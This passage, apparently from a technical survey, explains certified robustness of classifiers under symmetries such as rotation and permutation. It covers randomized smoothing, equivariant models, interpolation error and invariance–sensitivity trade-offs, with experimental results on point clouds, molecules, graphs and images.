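for every t, so it cannot exceed the minimum of the right-hand side over the group. That minimum itself has both properties, so it is the only solution. If d_in already ignores the symmetry, as the Hausdorff distance between point sets ignores the order of the points, the minimum leaves it unchanged.

Existing certificates carry over because of a short calculation. If f is equivariant, then

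t⁻¹∘f(t∘X') = t⁻¹∘t∘f(X') = f(X'),

so t drops out of the definition and only the ordinary condition on X' remains. An equivariant model is robust in the new sense exactly when it is robust in the old one, with the same ε and δ. The old certificate then applies to a larger set of inputs.

The definition refers to the symmetry of the task, while the 2022 theorem on orbits refers only to the symmetry of the model. Schuchardt and colleagues note that the earlier work did not address whether a constant prediction on the enlarged region is desirable.

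### Smoothing outputs other than classes

Smoothing an equivariant model requires that both the noise and the rule that combines the outputs for the noisy copies respect the symmetry. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction does this for rotations. Schuchardt and colleagues check four such rules for combining outputs.

| Rule for combining outputs | Symmetries of the output that it preserves | Limitation |
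|---|---|---|
| Majority vote for each component | Reorderings, and invariance | Needs discrete outputs |
| Average | Reorderings and all affine maps, including rotations | Certificate needs bounded outputs |
| Median of each coordinate | Reorderings and rescaling of coordinates | Fails for general rotations |
| Centre smoothing | Every distance-preserving map | Needs a distance that roughly obeys the triangle inequality |

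The coordinatewise median does not always rotate with the outputs. If the outputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, their median is (0, 0). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose median is (0, 0.71), but rotating the original median leaves it at (0, 0). Centre smoothing instead returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the output distribution. Distance-preserving maps send balls to balls of the same size, so this centre rotates with the outputs.

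### Point clouds, molecules and graphs

The point cloud experiment in the 2023 paper uses PointNet and DGCNN on ModelNet40 and counts only permutation as a symmetry, so the distance between two clouds is the one after the best matching of their points. With σ = 0.05, PointNet classified 88% of the test clouds correctly and DGCNN 90.4%. With σ = 0.25, these fell to 75.5% and 79.9%, and DGCNN's certified accuracy, the share of clouds that are correctly classified and certified, was up to 6.3 percentage points higher than PointNet's. Certificates reached a distance of at most 0.8, because using 10,000 noisy copies limits them to 3.2σ.

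For PointNet, 3DVerifier is a stronger alternative. It analyses the network's layers and proves robustness up to an average norm of 0.959, a figure Schuchardt and colleagues quote from the 3DVerifier paper. PointNet ignores the order of the points, so this number also holds for the distance after matching. 3DVerifier does not work for DGCNN.

For molecules, the task was to predict the force on every atom, with permutations, rotations and translations as symmetries. Schuchardt and colleagues trained DimeNet++, an equivariant network, on 1,000 configurations of each of eight molecules from the MD17 collection, and used centre smoothing with σ = 1 femtometre. The average test errors were between 0.19 and 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the certified bound on the change in the forces was on average 2 to 13 times smaller than the test error.

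A carbon–hydrogen bond is about 109,000 femtometres long, so a perturbation of 2 femtometres is about a fifty-thousandth of a bond. Schuchardt and colleagues are concerned more with measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps than with attackers. They also tried σ = 10 and σ = 100 femtometres, and both the certified distance and the bound on the forces grew roughly in proportion to σ.

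SphereNet had lower average test errors than SchNet (0.45 to 1.4 against 0.51 to 1.89) but weaker robustness guarantees. The certified bounds on changes in its predicted forces ranged from 0.35 to 1.61, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for SchNet. SphereNet's largest bound, 1.61 for malonaldehyde, exceeds its highest average test error. Certifying 1,000 configurations took about ten and a half hours on one GPU.

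On graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues use the graph edit distance and let the user set different costs for insertions and deletions. On the Citeseer citation network, with a budget of 25 for changes to the nodes' attributes, raising the cost of an insertion from 1 to 4 increased the certified accuracy from 6.6% to 23.4%. Part of the increase comes from the same budget now allowing only six insertions. But raising the cost of deletions had no noticeable effect, so insertions are evidently harder to certify against. On PROTEINS, a set of small graphs with one label each, deletions also mattered, and raising their cost could help more than raising the cost of insertions (61.2% against 55.6% at the same budget).

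The choice of the underlying certificate matters more than the costs. On the Cora-ML network, interval bound propagation, a loose method, certified edit distances of at most 10, while a convex relaxation of the same kind of network certified more than 50.

### Certifying a range of angles without invariance

None of this helps a classifier that reacts to rotation. For such classifiers, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply the noise to the rotation angle instead of the coordinates. The smoothed classifier runs g on copies of X turned by random angles, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent class. If the attacker first turns the input by γ, the total angles have mean γ, because successive turns add up. The Gaussian proof then applies to a single number, the angle,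 and f keeps its prediction whenever

|γ| < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 30° and p = 0.8, the certificate covers rotations of up to 25°, regardless of the size of the cloud. It covers only exact rotations, so it no longer applies if even one point moves slightly after the rotation.

If g is exactly invariant, it gives the same answer at every angle, so p = 1 and the true radius is unlimited. A program that draws 10,000 samples would still certify only about 96° for σ = 30°, even though the architecture already guarantees invariance at every angle.

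Point clouds suit this method because two rotations about the same fixed axis are exactly equivalent to one rotation by the sum of their angles. *3DeformRS* uses this method, and its certificates for 3° rotations do not weaken as the number of points grows, unlike those of three earlier methods that analyse the network. *3DCertify*, the strongest of the three, reported exact verification only for clouds of 64 points.

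The same idea covers rescaling, for which Gaussian noise on the coordinates does not preserve invariance. Scale factors multiply, so their logarithms add. If the logarithm of a random factor has standard deviation 0.2 and p = 0.8, the certificate covers factors between 0.85 and 1.18. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) uses multiplicative noise and tests it on gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power. Conventional noise distributions did not consistently beat it in those tests.

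### Interpolation on images

Rotating an image on a pixel grid by 15° twice does not give the same image as rotating it by 30° once, because each rotation interpolates pixel values. The proof then fails, since it requires the angles to add exactly. Fischer and colleagues measure the interpolation error, the norm of the difference between the two results, and find a high-probability bound E. They use ordinary Gaussian smoothing to make the base classifier robust to perturbations of norm up to E, then smooth the result again over the angle.

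The nesting is expensive. On CIFAR-10 they use 50 random angles with 15,000 noisy copies each, or 750,000 network runs per picture, which took 90 seconds. The certified accuracy at 30° was 19%, and four times as many angles raised it to 25%. On MNIST it was 85%. On the full ImageNet it was only 6% with an error bound meant to hold for 99% of pictures. For ImageNet they also estimated E from random attack angles, so formally this last guarantee is against a random attacker, not a worst-case one. (These are corrected figures. Fischer and colleagues found a bug after the original publication.)

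Interpolation causes a second difficulty. A defender usually sees only the altered input X' and not the original X. For distance-preserving groups this is harmless, since the alignment distance is symmetric. If the certified radius at X' exceeds the attacker's budget r, then X lies in the certified region around X', and both get the same class. However, rotating an interpolated image back does not recover the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute an interval for each pixel that must contain its original value, then bound E over all images consistent with those intervals.

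When interpolation is involved, *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, as in the ordinary certificate, on a grid of rotated copies of the picture instead of smoothing over the angle. Let R be the smallest certified radius on the grid. If every picture between two grid angles lies within R of a sampled copy, the whole range is safe. To check this, the method computes distances on a much finer grid and bounds how fast the squared distance can change between its points. The finer grid needs no network runs because it compares pictures, not predictions.

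Their certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30° was 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on ImageNet. The ImageNet result depended on the noise level, with 9.8% at σ = 0.25 and 20.0% at σ = 1.00. The best result came from σ = 0.50, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 46.2%.

### Rotation and noise certified together

*TSS* computes a certified radius R in pixel space, so it can reserve part of R for extra noise. If the attacker rotates the image and then adds noise of norm 0.05, then by the triangle inequality it is enough for every rotated image between the samples to lie within R − 0.05 of a sampled one. Li and colleagues also let the attacker change the brightness. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images.

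| Dataset | Rotation up to | Brightness change up to | Without noise | With noise of norm 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50° | 20% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | 10% | 70.2% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30° | 20% | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 30° | 20% | 26.8% | 26.6% |

This joint certificate doesn't assume invariance, but its noise budget is small. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 colour values, an attacker limited to a norm of 0.05 can change one value by about 13 of its 255 steps, or all of them by about a thirtieth of a step.

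A rough calculation shows how many network runs invariance saves. It uses an average MNIST digit as a point cloud with norm 10.67, with σ = 0.1 and noise of norm 0.1, as in the rotated-noise experiment. It also assumes the best case for a network that is not invariant, in which the network gives the same class to all 10,000 noisy copies at every angle. After the allowed failure probability is split among the angles, the grid needs an angle about every 2.2°, or 165 angles for a full turn. That takes 1.65 million network runs, compared with 10,000 for an invariant network. In three dimensions, the grid has to cover three directions of rotation and needs on the order of a million orientations.

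Later work has mostly moved to other threats. *GSmooth* (2022) describes the methods of Fischer and colleagues and of Li and colleagues as limited to simple transformations, and aims at more complex ones. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) gives one certificate for a joint budget, but for inputs with a discrete part, such as text, and a continuous part. It solves a one-dimensional Neyman–Pearson problem for each allowed change to the discrete part. With the usual kinds of text noise, the distribution of noisy texts depends only on how many changes the attacker makes, so there is no need to enumerate the changes. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) votes over computer-generated viewpoints of a radar image instead of noisy copies. It reports better accuracy under standard attacks,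 but this result is empirical, not certified. No newer certificate seems to combine a symmetry group with norm-bounded noise.

### Symmetries that change the right answer

Every orbit-based certificate assumes that the transformations preserve the true label, though its proof does not establish this. If the assumption is false, the certificate is still correct as a statement about f, but it guarantees a wrong answer.

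The MNIST experiment avoided this problem by merging 6 and 9 into one class. With separate classes, a rotation-invariant classifier that labels a 6 correctly still labels it a 6 after a half turn makes it a 9, and the certificate guarantees that no small perturbation will correct the error. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that a rotation-invariant distance suits outlining cell nuclei in microscope images but not classifying digits.

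The right symmetry group depends on the property being predicted, not on the type of data. Molecules that are mirror images of each other have equal internal energies, so a network that predicts energy should ignore reflections. But one form of carvone smells of spearmint and its mirror image smells of caraway. For an odour classifier that ignores reflections, such as one built like EnsPointNet, the alignment distance between the two forms is 0, so a certificate with any positive radius at one form also guarantees the same prediction for the other.

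A white arrow on a blue disc means "straight on" when it points up and "turn right" after a quarter turn clockwise, but a road sign that hangs 10° crooked keeps its meaning. Any group that contains the small turns also contains the large ones, because nine turns of 10° make a quarter turn. A classifier that is exactly invariant to 10° turns at every input is therefore also invariant to 90° turns. Smoothing over the angle works better here because it certifies a range of angles around one particular input, and that range can end before the meaning changes.

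The 2023 definition helps only partly. It requires robustness under the symmetries of the task, which Schuchardt and colleagues say must be known beforehand. A model with more symmetry than the task can fully meet the definition and still give the wrong class on the extra transformations, which the definition does not cover.

### Too much invariance inside the ball

Something similar can happen without a symmetry group. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter the true label but not the model's prediction. For a given MNIST digit, their program finds the closest training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and copies parts of the difference into the digit. They also edited 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results.

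One network they attacked had a proven accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On 100 automatically altered digits within that limit, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. People had switched to a new label on 37 of the digits, so a model that always returned the original label would have scored about the same. On the digits altered by hand, the network agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered were large enough to turn some digits into others.

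Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives X a different true label. A model whose prediction is constant over a radius larger than ε* around X mislabels some input within that radius. If the prediction is constant only up to ε*, it may still differ for larger changes that preserve the true label, such as a shift. Avoiding both errors would require a distance that places every input of X's class closer to X than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, since a nearest-neighbour rule using it would always be right.

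The alignment distance is a partial solution. With the correct group, it assigns zero distance to one large family of meaningless changes, without enlarging the ball in other directions. If the group is wrong, it can also assign zero distance to changes that alter the meaning. For example, if the group includes all rotations, a 6 can be turned into a 9, so ε* for the 6 drops to almost zero.

One reply is that the radii in the experiment are unusually large. A change of 0.4 in all 784 pixels has a Euclidean norm of 11.2. The certificates for MNIST point clouds with an average norm of 10.67 reach only 0.32 at σ = 0.1. Changes that small will rarely turn one shape into another, so for these certificates the risk lies mainly in the choice of group. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 per pixel were more vulnerable to the study's altered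 digits than an undefended network.

Some studies find that training against norm-bounded noise reduces robustness to rotation, and that training against rotation reduces robustness to norm-bounded noise. Schuchardt and Günnemann reply that the two such studies they discuss did not examine models that are invariant by design, and that their own certificates are meant to measure a model's robustness, not to resolve this trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues themselves mention a result that points the other way. For robust networks, it is hard to find two inputs with different true labels and nearly the same internal representation. They regard this as a separate question because their argument concerns the final class, not the earlier layers.

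Exact symmetry also limits how far a certificate can overreach. Suppose an invariant classifier is right about X and about Y, which belong to different classes, with certified radii r_X and r_Y. Then

r_X + r_Y ≤ d(X, Y),

where d is the alignment distance. Otherwise the ball around X would overlap the ball around the aligned copy of Y, and inputs in the overlap would have two classes. Adding transformations to the group can only lower d(X, Y), so it leaves less room for large radii.

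Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar effect in training. When they trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts each digit and then adds noise, high robust accuracy became harder to reach as the noise limit grew. These networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, although those trained against large noise still did worse than an undefended network.
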